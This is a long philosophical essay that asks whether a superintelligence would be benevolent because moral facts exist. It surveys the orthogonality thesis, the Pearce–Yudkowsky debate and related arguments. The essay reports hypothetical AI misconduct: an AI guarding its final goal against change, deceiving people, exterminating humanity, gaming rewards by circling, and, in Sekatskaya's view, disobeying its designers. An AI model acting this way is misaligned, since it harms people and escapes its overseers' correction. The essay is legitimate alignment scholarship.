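# Would a superintelligence become benevolent because morality is real?

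## The claim and the four premises it needs

Some philosophers and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally good and act on it. If they are right, a superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, would be benevolent even if its makers made no effort to ensure it. This claim has to rule out the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would kill humans without malice, because they consist of matter that could become paperclips.

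### Intelligence and final goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The paperclip maximiser might take up mining, for example, but it would stop if it found a better source of metal. Everyone agrees that greater intelligence changes an agent's instrumental goals, but there is dispute about whether it also changes final goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that it need not. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where "orthogonal" means at right angles. Intelligence and final goals are like two axes at right angles, and each point on the graph is a possible agent.

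Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so an agent can be highly intelligent whatever its goals are. He allows some exceptions at the margins. A very stupid system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis, which Stuart Armstrong later defended at length, concerns only what is possible, not how likely anyone is to build a paperclip maximiser or how hard it would be to build a superintelligence that respects human beings.

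The thesis is closely related to David Hume's account of motivation. Hume held that beliefs alone, even beliefs about what it would be good to do, cannot move anyone to act; a desire is also needed. If Hume is right, an AI could learn everything there is to learn, including ethics, without its desires changing. Bostrom draws support from Hume, but his thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent and never acquire those particular beliefs. Its workings might even be so alien that nothing in them corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

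Defenders of orthogonality also attribute the appeal of the opposite view to the mind projection fallacy, the error of mistaking a feature of one's own mind for a feature of the world that every mind must register. *Mind Projection Fallacy*, an entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, gives the example of a person who enjoys chocolate, concludes that tastiness is a property of the chocolate, and expects everyone else to like it too. The physicist E. T. Jaynes coined the term, mainly to describe people who treat probabilities as properties of objects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied it to minds in general in an essay of the same name on the site Read the Sequences. Old science fiction magazines showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, and he suggests that the artists never asked what a giant insect would find attractive. Someone who finds it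 obvious that suffering matters more than paperclips, and expects a superintelligence to find it obvious too, may be making the same mistake.

Moral realists can reply to the charge of projection. If some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants, as moral realism holds, then someone who expects other minds to notice moral facts need not be projecting. The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares this to mathematics, where a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who work on the same theorem will all reach the same result. Critics therefore cannot accuse realists of projection without first assuming that realism is false. But this reply doesn't show that every mind would care about moral facts. Even if those facts exist independently of minds, the tendency to care about them may belong only to some minds, in which case someone who expects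 every mind to care is projecting.

### The argument written out

What the argument requires is easier to see in the form of premises.

1. Moral realism: there are moral truths that hold independently of what anyone thinks or wants.
2. Moral knowability: a sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
3. Moral internalism, in a strong form: an agent that knows a moral truth is thereby moved to act on it, and this motive prevails over its other goals.
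4. What the moral truths require is good for humans.

The four premises are meant to show that a superintelligence would act in ways that are good for humans. Realism, knowability and internalism together imply the convergence claim, that sufficiently intelligent minds end up with the same, or nearly the same, final goals. The remaining premise is that humans would welcome those goals.

Moral realism alone is not enough to make a superintelligence benevolent, as Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, points out in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He was replying to Müller and Cannon, who had argued that a superintelligence would surpass humans at ethics as at everything else, and so would see that it ought not to kill people in pursuit of its goal. Häggström takes their example of a superintelligence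 whose goal is to win at the board game Go, and supposes it learns that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments. It would probably agree and carry on, because it cares about Go. For the commandments to stop it, they would have to be the objective morality, the machine would have to be able to find that out, and finding it out would have to compel it to act accordingly. Häggström calls these three conditions together the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts that they all hold, but concedes that if they do, most of his own reasoning about the paperclip maximiser fails.

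He calls moral knowability "moral cognitivism", which can mislead. Philosophers ordinarily use "cognitivism" for the view that moral statements can be true or false, and *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) follows that usage. A cognitivist in this ordinary sense may believe that the moral truth can never be discovered or even, like the error theorists, that moral statements are systematically false.

Following a suggestion of Armstrong's, Häggström pictures an AI that revises its final goal from time to time as tracing a path through the space of possible goals, and asks where the path could settle. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could settle on nearly any goal. If the Tall Order holds, it could settle only on the goal that morality prescribes. There might also be a modest number of goals where it could settle, in which case the designers would need to start the AI near a good one.

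### Whether there are moral truths, and whether an AI could find them

Most metaethicists favour moral realism. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which about 65 per cent of them accepted or leaned towards realism and about 26 per cent accepted or leaned towards its denial. Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who doubts the orthogonality thesis, puts the probability of realism at about 85 per cent. He adds a wager that if realism is false, nothing matters and it is not bad that everyone dies, so one may as well reason as though realism were true. He gives the wager a 50 per cent chance of working, so he adds half of the remaining 15 points and reaches 92.5 per cent. But the wager bears at most on what people should worry about. The relevant figure for the argument is 85 per cent, because an AI cannot discover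 moral facts if there are none.

Adelstein's more interesting argument is that an AI able to grasp facts about mathematics and about what is possible should be able to grasp moral facts too. He says an AI capable of taking over the world would have to know calculus, and know that there can't be married bachelors. Nobody learns such facts by measuring things, and on his version of realism, moral facts are similarly non-natural. He sees no more reason to expect a reasoner that is general in every other respect to have a blind spot for ethics than to have one for black holes.

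Adelstein also relies on a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday, so he prefers agony next Tuesday to slight pain on any other day. Adelstein thinks a fully rational person would see that the day of the week makes no difference, and that a vastly superhuman mind would likewise see that paperclips are not worth pursuing. Bostrom discusses the same case and argues that even if the man's preference is irrational, he could still plan faultlessly, which is all that intelligence means in the orthogonality thesis. Similarly, even if any fully rational agent would understand certain moral facts, an agent might lack the faculty needed to understand them and still be formidable.

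Adelstein answers that planning is only one part of reasoning and that a machine with general intelligence would have the rest. But the comparison with mathematics is looser than his argument needs. A mathematician whose proof goes wrong can eventually find the faulty step, whereas a person with false moral views need not have made any such mistake. Allan Gibbard's example is a Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering and is fully coherent. One commenter on Adelstein's argument compared the space of possible beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a coherent and defensible set of views. Reasoning leads thinkers to different centres depending on where they began, and nothing marks the true one. Adelstein replied that reasoning does more than make beliefs coherent, since it allows people to grasp deep new truths. Perhaps it does, but he needed the comparison with mathematics to show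 that reasoning would do this in ethics, for a mind that did not start with anything like human moral beliefs.

A smaller problem is that a superintelligence able to find the moral truth might not do so. Häggström thinks it is unclear how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals, and suspects that this depends on its design. It would probably learn a good deal of ethics for other reasons, however. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Adelstein quotes with approval, observes that a paperclip maximiser would master human moral philosophy to deceive people. Aaronson grants that it might never apply what it learned to its own goal, but says this is not obvious.

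### Whether knowing them would move it

Moral internalism is the least well supported of the four premises. In the PhilPapers survey, 41 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45 per cent towards externalism, its denial. If views on realism and internalism were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. The true share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to be externalists. Many internalists also hold only a conditional version, on which moral judgement motivates people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational, and they often add that other motives can defeat the moral one. A superintelligence might not meet the condition, or another motive, such as a desire to make paperclips, might defeat its moral one. Even the strong version that Dung formulates, on which anyone who sincerely judges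 that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it, is not enough for the convergence claim, because other motives could still outweigh the moral one.

Dung nevertheless grants strong internalism for the sake of argument, and finds that it does not help. The standard objection to internalism is the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well, perhaps well enough to teach it, but is not moved by it. Strong internalists accept that such people exist, but deny that they are making a genuine moral judgement when they say "I ought". Strong internalism therefore still allows for a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine was not sincerely judging that killing is wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting".

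His point also reveals an ambiguity in the word "know". If knowing a moral truth only requires being able to state it, defend it and apply it to new cases, a superintelligence would very likely know the moral truths, if there are any, but it might not care about them. If knowing a moral truth also requires being moved by it, internalism is secure, but the knowability premise becomes doubtful, because even great intelligence doesn't ensure that a machine will know anything in this more demanding sense. The argument is valid only if "know" has the same meaning throughout, and it is hard to find a meaning that makes both premises plausible.

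There is also a positive reason to expect a superintelligence to keep its final goal. An agent considering a new final goal can judge it only by the goal it already has. In Häggström's example, a paperclip maximiser wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead, works out which goal would lead to more paperclips, and keeps its own. It would switch if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did. Dung compares a footballer who wants his team to win and so has reason not to become someone who wants the other team to win. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why so clever a machine could not rise above its narrow outlook, Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He later admitted that this reply is somewhat circular, since it assumes that such stable final goals are possible, and the Tall Order would make them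 impossible.

Humans, at least, seem to revise their final goals fairly often, and Steve Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) builds an argument on how they do it. He first observes that nobody can program a complicated goal in full. Even the goal of maximising paperclips leaves open whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that will never clip anything because all the paper has gone into making them. An AI with such a goal would have to learn what its goal is, and Petersen thinks it would do this by seeking coherence, adjusting its beliefs, plans and candidate goals until they fit together.

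Coherence also has to extend over time. Petersen returns to the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays. As the philosopher Sharon Street noticed, if this man books a painful operation for a Tuesday, he had better hire thugs to take him there, because on the day he will want to cancel. A coherent agent cooperates with its future selves. But software can split and duplicate, so no sharp line separates an AI's future selves from its descendants. Petersen argues that no sharp line separates the AI from its predecessors either, and he counts its human designers among them. The AI therefore has to include its designers' purposes in what it makes coherent, and eventually everyone's, since no sharp line divides the designers from other people. Petersen suggests that working out one's own goals by reasoning impartially over the goals of all creatures is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

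None of this requires moral realism, nor do Ben Goertzel's theses about AIs raised with human values. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He makes an exception for goals so simple that an AI would not have to learn them, so the danger would remain if engineers could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size. The step that leads back to the designers seems the most doubtful. What they intended is excellent evidence of what they meant the goal to be, but an AI will be guided by that evidence only if it already aims at what they meant.

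Peter Railton's argument, which Dung reports, is more empirical. Railton hypothesizes that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as part of the evidence. If so, a system that developed general intelligence would acquire moral sensitivity by default, and engineers could not easily remove it without damaging the system's other abilities. Dung answers that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals and is compatible with a link between intelligence and skill in moral reasoning, so a machine might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips.

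That is a little hasty, because by responsiveness Railton may mean being moved by moral features as well as noticing them. Dung has some evidence against this stronger reading from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by maximising a reward signal. Designers can train a system to excel at almost any reward, including foolish ones, and game-playing systems have scored many points by moving endlessly in circles instead of playing. He leaves open whether foolish rewards could produce the broad competence of a superintelligence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the opposite view, again without relying on realism, and dismisses paperclip scenarios as highly unrealistic because they assume that intelligence and values are absolutely separate.

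The most ambitious argument of this kind is Alan Gewirth's, from 1978. He argues that anyone who acts for a purpose must regard that purpose as good. She cannot act for any purpose without freedom and well-being, so she must regard these as necessary goods and claim a right to them. She bases this claim only on being an agent with purposes, so she must grant the same right to all other agents or contradict herself. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, András Kornai (2014) applies this argument to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with at least human levels of autonomy and rationality. He proposes that researchers turn Gewirth's reasoning into a formal, machine-checkable proof. He thinks such a proof would bind every AI able to follow it, much as the proof that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass binds everyone.

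Kornai does not have the proof, and he acknowledges that two problems would remain even if he did. An AI might not recognise humans as agents, much as humans fail to recognise goldfish as agents, and it might live with a contradiction, as people do. The second problem seems to undermine the comparison with geometry, because an AI cannot square the circle but could contradict itself by ignoring Gewirth's principle and still make its paperclips. Kornai hopes for a further theorem showing that no system of reasoning could outdo those that accept the principle, which would at least put offenders at a disadvantage. The paperclip maximiser also might never reach the contradiction, because needing freedom to make paperclips is not the same as claiming a right to it. David Pearce offers a different kind of reason for an AI to be benevolent, which is that fully understanding suffering already involves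 caring about it. Yudkowsky disputes this.

### Whether they would be good for humans

A superintelligence that finds the moral truth and acts on it would follow morality rather than its makers, so how humans would fare depends on what the objective values are. Sekatskaya argues that if realism is true and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will follow the objective values whatever its designers want, and will have a duty to disobey instructions that conflict with them. She expects it to reject any list of values that treats it as a mere tool. She sees a decent chance, but no certainty, that humans and AIs would agree on values, because even under realism it remains an open question what the moral values are and how anyone discovers them. She also thinks that an agent can recognise a duty and not carry it out, since free agents can do wrong.

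Humans might fare very badly if a superintelligence acted on the true morality. Häggström recalls a possibility raised in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which values only the total of pleasure minus suffering. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to convert all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement that yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so everyone would die. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe becomes hedonium. But people can choose this compromise only if they can still choose the AI's values, and they cannot if the convergence claim is true. Adelstein and Dung both respond that if human extinction were morally good, humans ought not to resist it. That may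 be right ethically, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the superintelligence would be good for humans.

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) reaches a similar result from a kinder starting point. He imagines a superintelligence that is fully altruistic, respects human interests and knows more about human minds than humans do. It finds that conscious creatures suffer far more than they notice, because evolution has given them an "existence bias" that makes them cling to life. It also finds, by analysing human values, that people implicitly care more about reducing suffering than about increasing happiness. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that it would be best if no more conscious beings came into existence on Earth. Anti-natalists, who think it is bad to be born, generally want humanity to end peacefully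 because people stop having children, and do not propose to kill anyone.

Metzinger offers this as a thought experiment and attaches no probability to it. He allows that its empirical premise about the balance of suffering might be false, or that the superintelligence might make it false by helping people change their brains. He also denies that there are objective moral facts for the machine to discover; it only makes human values consistent with one another and with the evidence. So the thought experiment does not depend on moral realism, and it is a problem even for people who would be content with an AI that took human values seriously. He finds it easy to predict that humans would respond to the machine's advice by immediately declaring war on it.

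## David Pearce: to understand suffering fully is to care about it

Metzinger stipulates that his imagined superintelligence is altruistic. David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in every sentient species, thinks altruism would come with the right kind of intelligence. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he concedes that the two look unrelated, and that a malevolent God or a callous superintelligence is not obviously incoherent. But he thinks they look unrelated only because people picture intelligence as the skill at formal reasoning that IQ tests measure. A "full-spectrum superintelligence", as he calls it, would also master subjective experience. It could take any creature's point of view and know what it is like to be that creature, and Pearce holds that no mind could do this and remain indifferent.

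### Indifference as an intellectual failure

Pearce never numbers his steps, but with some help from his later essay *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020) they come to something like this:

1. Intelligence includes representing the world adequately.
2. The experiences of other creatures are part of the world, as real as their bodies.
3. To represent agony adequately is to feel what it is like, and agony feels bad by its very nature.
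4. A mind that represented everyone's experiences adequately would see that its own are not special, and would give them no extra weight.
5. So a mind that is indifferent to the agony of others has failed to understand something.

Pearce tries to show that agony is bad by its very nature by imagining a world physically identical to ours in which nobody feels anything. Surgeons there would still give patients anaesthetics, but the anaesthetics would be a waste of money. In our world, he thinks, it makes no sense to suppose that one is in unbearable agony that doesn't matter. This is hard to deny if "matter" means "matter to the person in agony". Pearce must then show that the agony also has to matter to anyone else who understands it.

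His model case is mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which people feel on their own bodies what they see happening to someone else. If you cut yourself in front of such a person, Pearce says, they are liable to feel a stab of pain as acute as yours, and your pleasure pleases them too. They can hardly set out to hurt you, because they would be hurting themselves. He allows that they can still do harm, since they have the ordinary human limits on reasoning about what is best for everyone. A full-spectrum superintelligence would extend their ability to all thoughts and feelings, and would lack those limits.

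Clever sociopaths seem to be a counterexample, because some do well on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but don't care. Pearce answers that people can represent another's pain more or less fully. The sociopath knows that the victim is in pain but has a poor grasp of what the pain is like. Pearce sees this as an extreme form of an error that everyone makes, because the world seems to each of us to centre on ourselves. Natural selection favoured this illusion because it helped our ancestors to reproduce. Pearce suggests that "perhaps we're all quasi-sociopaths" by the standards of a future superintelligence.

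But a person can be selfish without believing anything false. She may know that she is one person among billions, and that a stranger's toothache feels to the stranger just as hers feels to her, and still care more about her own. One of Pearce's own predictions is also some evidence against his view. He imagines brain scanners that let people read one another's minds, and predicts that most people would find this traumatic and most relationships would collapse, because so many human thoughts are ill-natured. If he is right, better access to other minds does not by itself make people kinder. He could reply that these people would still have their egocentric bias. In that case, benevolence comes from losing the bias, and he needs a reason to think that intelligence removes it.

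Anyone who accepts Pearce's definition of full-spectrum superintelligence has already accepted much of his conclusion. He requires such a superintelligence to be able to tell the important from the trivial, and he later adds that pleasure and pain are what reveal the difference. Dung's discussion of moral knowledge depended on a similar choice about whether "knowing" a moral truth includes being moved by it. Pearce openly chooses the more demanding sense, in which it does. He is entitled to define the term this way, but an AI might then be able to take over the world without being superintelligent in his sense.

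### Which minds the argument covers

Pearce thinks ordinary digital computers are not conscious and never will be. His reason is the binding problem. A brain processes an object's colour, shape and motion in different places, using billions of separate cells, yet a person is a single subject who experiences one object, and nobody knows how this happens. He argues that a digital computer could at most be a collection of separate specks of experience, no more a unified mind than the population of China is. He suggests that brains achieve this unity through extremely brief quantum states, but calls this explanation "only conjecture".

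A machine with no experiences cannot understand suffering in Pearce's sense, so his argument gives it no reason to be kind. Pearce acknowledges this, and says that someone might program such a machine to convert all the matter it could reach into "utilitronium", another name for hedonium, or into "dolorium", matter arranged for maximum suffering, and it would not understand the difference. In HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), a collection of his posts, he accepts the orthogonality thesis for AI that is not sentient. He and Yudkowsky therefore agree that intelligence would not make a paperclip maximiser running on ordinary hardware benevolent, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky most.

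Pearce has taken reassurance about such machines from a separate claim, that without consciousness they would be too limited to defeat us. In 2012 he argued that a machine unable to take up a human point of view would have to predict people by calculating the physics of their brains, which would take longer than the age of the universe. He has since become less sure. In posts on HedWeb (2026) he says that advances in AI "completely blindsided" him and that he is very cautious about putting an upper limit on what unconscious machines can do. He gives the example of chess. People whose brains cannot bind what they see into whole objects play worse than other people, but the program Stockfish beats everyone even though it sees nothing. A machine might likewise be able to predict and manipulate people without sharing their feelings.

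Pearce also does not think a benevolent superintelligence would favour humans as they are. He compares human-friendly superintelligence to an "Aryan-friendly" one, and doubts that a benevolent mind would want "omnivorous killer apes" to keep walking the Earth. He writes that a factory-farmed pig is at least as sentient as a toddler who cannot yet talk. He thinks a full-spectrum superintelligence could not wantonly hurt you, but it might turn your matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel".

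It might also turn everything, including existing creatures, into utilitronium. Pearce acknowledges that this seems the opposite of friendly, but adds that the objection depends on common-sense ideas about personal identity that a superintelligence might not share. By 2025 he was asking whether designers could add a rule against killing, since a machine that aimed only to maximise happiness or minimise suffering would presumably wipe humans out. But the original claim was attractive because designers would not have to do anything. So even if Pearce's argument succeeds, it does not establish the last of the four premises, that a superintelligence would be good for humans.

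### The exchange with Yudkowsky

In 2013 Pearce and Yudkowsky argued about this in the comments of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Yudkowsky described a paperclip maximiser that accurately models which actions lead to which outcomes and always takes the action it expects to produce the most paperclips. It decides whether to change its own design in the same way. If there are humans around, it models them too, and it can work out how much they want to be happy, what they will do to avoid pain, and even why some of them write essays on the ineffable appeal of happiness. It feels neither pleasure nor pain, but nothing people do because of their feelings surprises it, and it uses what it knows about them to make paperclips.

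Pearce could not see how such a machine could discover that agony exists and leave its goals unchanged. He said that anyone who is not profoundly disturbed by torture has not understood it. Yudkowsky replied that this conflates two senses of "understand". One can understand an experience by being able to predict and explain everything about it, or by undergoing it. A machine that is good at controlling the world will need to predict experiences, but it need not rebuild itself to undergo them.

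He added that if understanding an experience did require having it, this would apply to Pearce too. Suppose a conscious paperclip maximiser found paperclips as compelling as we find relief from agony. Pearce could not claim to understand its experience until he too felt compelled to make paperclips above all else. Few people would accept that they are missing a reason to make paperclips, so it is hard to see why the machine must be missing a reason to prevent pain.

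Earlier in the discussion, Pearce had explained why he treated paperclips and pain differently. He granted that someone could turn a human being into a paperclip fanatic, perhaps with electrodes in the brain's reward centres. But a fanatic who learned some neuroscience would discover that paperclips seemed valuable only because of signals from those centres, and would lose their appeal if a drug blocked the signals. Pearce argued that agony and bliss do not derive their value from something else in this way. He later doubted that any kind of felt value could exist without drawing on pleasure and pain.

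This difference is interesting, but it supports Pearce's argument less than he wants. People who learn how hormones attach parents to their children do not usually conclude that their children don't matter, so an intelligent fanatic might learn where his love of paperclips came from and keep it. Yudkowsky's simpler objection was that nobody would build a paperclip maximiser by making paperclips pleasant to it. It would just calculate which action led to the most paperclips and take that action, so there would be no pleasure for neuroscience to expose.

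Yudkowsky also had a theory about why Pearce's view is tempting. When a person feels that happiness is desirable, a mechanism in her brain is directing her to pursue it. She can't observe this mechanism through introspection, so desirability seems to be a property of happiness itself. When she imagines another mind that truly knows what happiness is, she unknowingly imagines it with the same mechanism, and so expects it to pursue happiness too. This is the mind projection fallacy applied to feelings. The theory would explain why Pearce's view seems right to him even if it is false, but it doesn't prove the view false.

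Yudkowsky was describing a mistake he thinks he once made. He read Pearce's work at sixteen, and around 1996 he believed that happiness was preferable as a matter of fact and that any mind that knew this fact would be motivated by it. He thought a good person had a duty to become as intelligent as possible in order to be as happy as possible. He gave up these views in 2003, when he concluded that he could explain the feeling of desirability by how brains work, and that someone could therefore build a mind without that feeling.

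Yudkowsky still thinks moral judgements can be true. He told Pearce so in 2013, and said that a universe full of happiness really is better than one full of paperclips. He denies only that knowing this would move every mind. Even so, Pearce has since attributed the orthogonality thesis to an assumption, at the research institute where Yudkowsky works, that value judgements are neither true nor false.

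Pearce said that he did not need moral realism, because it is irrational to put a weak preference before a strong one. In his example, Jane wants a hamburger that she would enjoy only slightly more than a veggieburger, while the cow has a far stronger interest in not having its throat cut. If Jane considered the matter from no particular point of view, as scientists consider the world, she would act on the stronger preference even though it is not hers. Pearce thought this followed from the rule in decision theory that an agent should maximise expected utility. But the rule refers to the agent's own expected utility, so the cow's preferences count only if the agent cares about the cow. Yudkowsky replied that Pearce's argument requires a fact to determine, at some point, what a mind does, however that mind is built. Pearce had not described how this could happen.

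### From feeling to helping

Pearce disputed the suggestion that the desirability of happiness is only the brain's way of directing behaviour. He pointed out that people can feel bliss without desire, as heroin users are said to. He added that blocking the brain's dopamine system and stimulating certain opioid receptors produces pleasure without motivation, while the reverse treatment produces desire without pleasure. Yudkowsky, who said he was near the limit of what he could say with confidence, replied that a heroin user may want nothing while the drug lasts but will want the drug again once it wears off. He suspected that a being incapable of any desire would also be incapable of happiness.

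Pearce may well be right in this exchange, but that would weaken his larger argument. If someone can feel perfect bliss and want nothing, then feeling and motivation are separable, and a mind could know exactly how bliss feels without being moved to bring it about for anyone. He could rest his argument on agony instead, which seems much harder to separate from the wish that it would stop. But in a 2025 HedWeb post, he notes that a few Buddhist monks who set themselves on fire appear completely indifferent to the pain, and says he has no adequate explanation.

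Suppose, though, that whoever feels agony always wants it to end. A mind that feels another creature's agony then has a reason to stop feeling it, which it can do by helping the creature, looking away or switching off its own sympathy. Pearce himself has suggested that a full-spectrum superintelligence "may opt to wear blinkers" and remain ignorant of the worst suffering. He seems to have in mind a future after suffering has ended, when nobody needs to know about it, but a mind that could put on blinkers would be tempted to do so while others were still suffering.

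Pearce can answer that the creature's agony continues when nobody else feels it, and that an impartial mind would care about it anyway. An impartial mind would, but then it would help because it is impartial, and shared feeling would add little. His own work also suggests this. In 2026 he wrote on HedWeb that anyone who really understood suicidal despair, other than in a detached and abstract way, would go insane, and that he doesn't really understand what he writes about. Yet he has devoted his life to ending such suffering. He seems to care a great deal about suffering he understands only from a distance, and by his own account understanding it better would make him less able to help.

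A participant in the 2013 discussion raised the further objection that a paperclip maximiser might model people so accurately that the models were conscious and suffered. Part of the machine would then feel pain, which Yudkowsky thought quite likely, but that part need not influence what the machine did. Pearce can reply that in a unified mind, whatever feels the pain also makes the decisions. But he now thinks engineers could attach a sentient module to an unconscious AI. The module could explore conscious experience while the rest of the system had no access to what it felt. If the module could report its findings in words, the AI could learn a great deal about suffering without changing its goals.

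Yudkowsky has not changed his mind either. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book, he and Nate Soares write that a superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. They say they care about minds of every kind, including ones that run on transistors, so they don't object to how far Pearce's concern extends beyond humans.

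When the book came out, Pearce remarked that someone who cares only about reducing suffering could not lose, because a superintelligence would either abolish suffering or kill everyone who suffers. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that a superintelligence that expected to meet others in space would want to know whether it could trust them, and might simulate in detail how they came to exist, including the suffering of the creatures that built them. Pearce answered that simulations on digital computers cannot suffer. He then supposed, for the sake of argument, that he was wrong and that a digital superintelligence could feel pleasure and pain. He said that no creature anywhere enjoys agony and hates bliss, and asked why such a machine would not side with all sentient beings.

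In a reply reproduced on HedWeb, Yudkowsky said that these machines would know exactly how compelling your pain is to you, "but not by sympathy", and that this knowledge would not affect their own preferences. Pearce responded that his own feelings are not connected to Yudkowsky's either, but that he would still never harm Yudkowsky, because he knows that he himself is nothing special. He asked why a superintelligence would be different.

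One answer is that Pearce already cares about other people, so knowing that he is nothing special only removes any good excuse for leaving some of them out. A machine that cared about nobody could know that it was nothing special and still have no concern to extend to others. This knowledge doesn't affect humans very reliably either, even though they start with some sympathy. Most scientifically educated people would agree that they are not the centre of the universe, and most of them eat meat from factory farms. Pearce had conceded much the same in 2013, when he said that a greater ability to see things from another's perspective did not guarantee that anyone would act on it, and that growing concern for animals had not yet ended factory farming.

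## Stuart Armstrong: high intelligence can serve almost any goal

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked which goals a highly intelligent machine could have and which of those machines people could build. He expected some opponents of moral realism to find the orthogonality thesis too obvious to need defending, but he defended it because so many people denied it. Among them he mentions the AI researcher Mark Waser, some online critics of Bostrom, and Kornai, who hoped to turn Gewirth's argument into a formal proof.

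Waser holds that ethical behaviour is an attractor for goal-driven systems, a state they tend to reach from many starting points. In *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* (2014), he argues again that any intelligence with enough foresight will see that it can't ignore everyone else for long before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman had replied in 2010 that an AI might be too powerful for humans to threaten. Waser answers that many diverse minds do better than one immense mind, so sociability will win eventually, though he concedes that a badly designed AI could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem. Even if he is right about the long run, he has given the AI only an instrumental reason to be nice. Armstrong notes that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once this no longer served its purpose.

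Armstrong sets aside the debate over moral realism because philosophers disagree even about what realism means, and no experiment can currently settle the matter. He considers the question of what motivations people could program into an AI mainly empirical, and he hopes the answer will help show which kinds of agent would respond to moral arguments. Nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to refuse to detonate because people will die, and he asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave any differently. In an earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence*, he says more informally that many people assume a smart enough AI would figure out the right morality, and that he wants to make them argue for it.

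### What he defends

Armstrong defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals effectively in varied and general situations, with limited knowledge and resources, however the agent works inside. He thinks "efficiency" would be a better word, but keeps the usual one. He also defines goals by what an agent does, so an agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting points. For example, if an agent ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, ice cream is among its goals.

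Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. Like Bostrom, he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as impressing people who want it to be much less efficient. He also excludes goals that are too complicated to use, because an agent could not function if describing its goal took five planets' worth of material, or if checking the goal took twenty years each time. He allows impossible goals, since an intelligent agent could spend its time trying to disprove a basic rule of logic.

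The remaining claim is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. Armstrong argues for this directly for theoretical agents. For AIs that people could build, he does not claim to have proved it, and he defends the weaker thesis that high intelligence constrains an agent's possible final goals extremely little. He thinks this weaker thesis has nearly all the practical implications of the original.

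### Theoretical agents

Armstrong starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter describes in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run it exactly, but computable approximations exist.

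AIXI follows the same procedure whatever the reward is for. It will pursue paperclips if it receives a reward for each one, or save lives if it receives a reward for each life saved. Armstrong concludes that, at least in theory, an extremely intelligent agent could have any goal that someone can measure.

Armstrong extends the argument from AIXI to agents that could physically exist by imagining that an AIXI-like super-agent is asked to design an AI that would run in our world and pursue the super-agent's goal. If the super-agent could succeed, then such an AI is possible, even though the super-agent itself is not physically possible. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore claim that for some goal the super-agent could not succeed. They must also claim that a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources would fail to build an AI with that goal, and that no training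 or evolutionary pressure could ever produce one. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

Armstrong acknowledges that most of them follow from the single claim that no efficient real-world agent could have the goal in question, so they are not independent reasons to believe him. Someone who thinks that intelligence brings benevolence could accept them all. But AIXI never stops to evaluate its reward, so this person would have to explain why every intelligent agent that could physically exist must do so and then come to prefer something better.

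### AIs at the human level

Armstrong next argues that if people can build an AI about as capable as an average human, they can probably build one with a goal similar to any that a person has ever had. This is clearest if the AI is a digital copy of that person's brain. Human goals vary a great deal. There have been saints, serial killers, firefighters and crowds who enjoyed public executions. Even scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton and Shirō Ishii, whom Armstrong lists among the few who showed genuinely evil behaviour.

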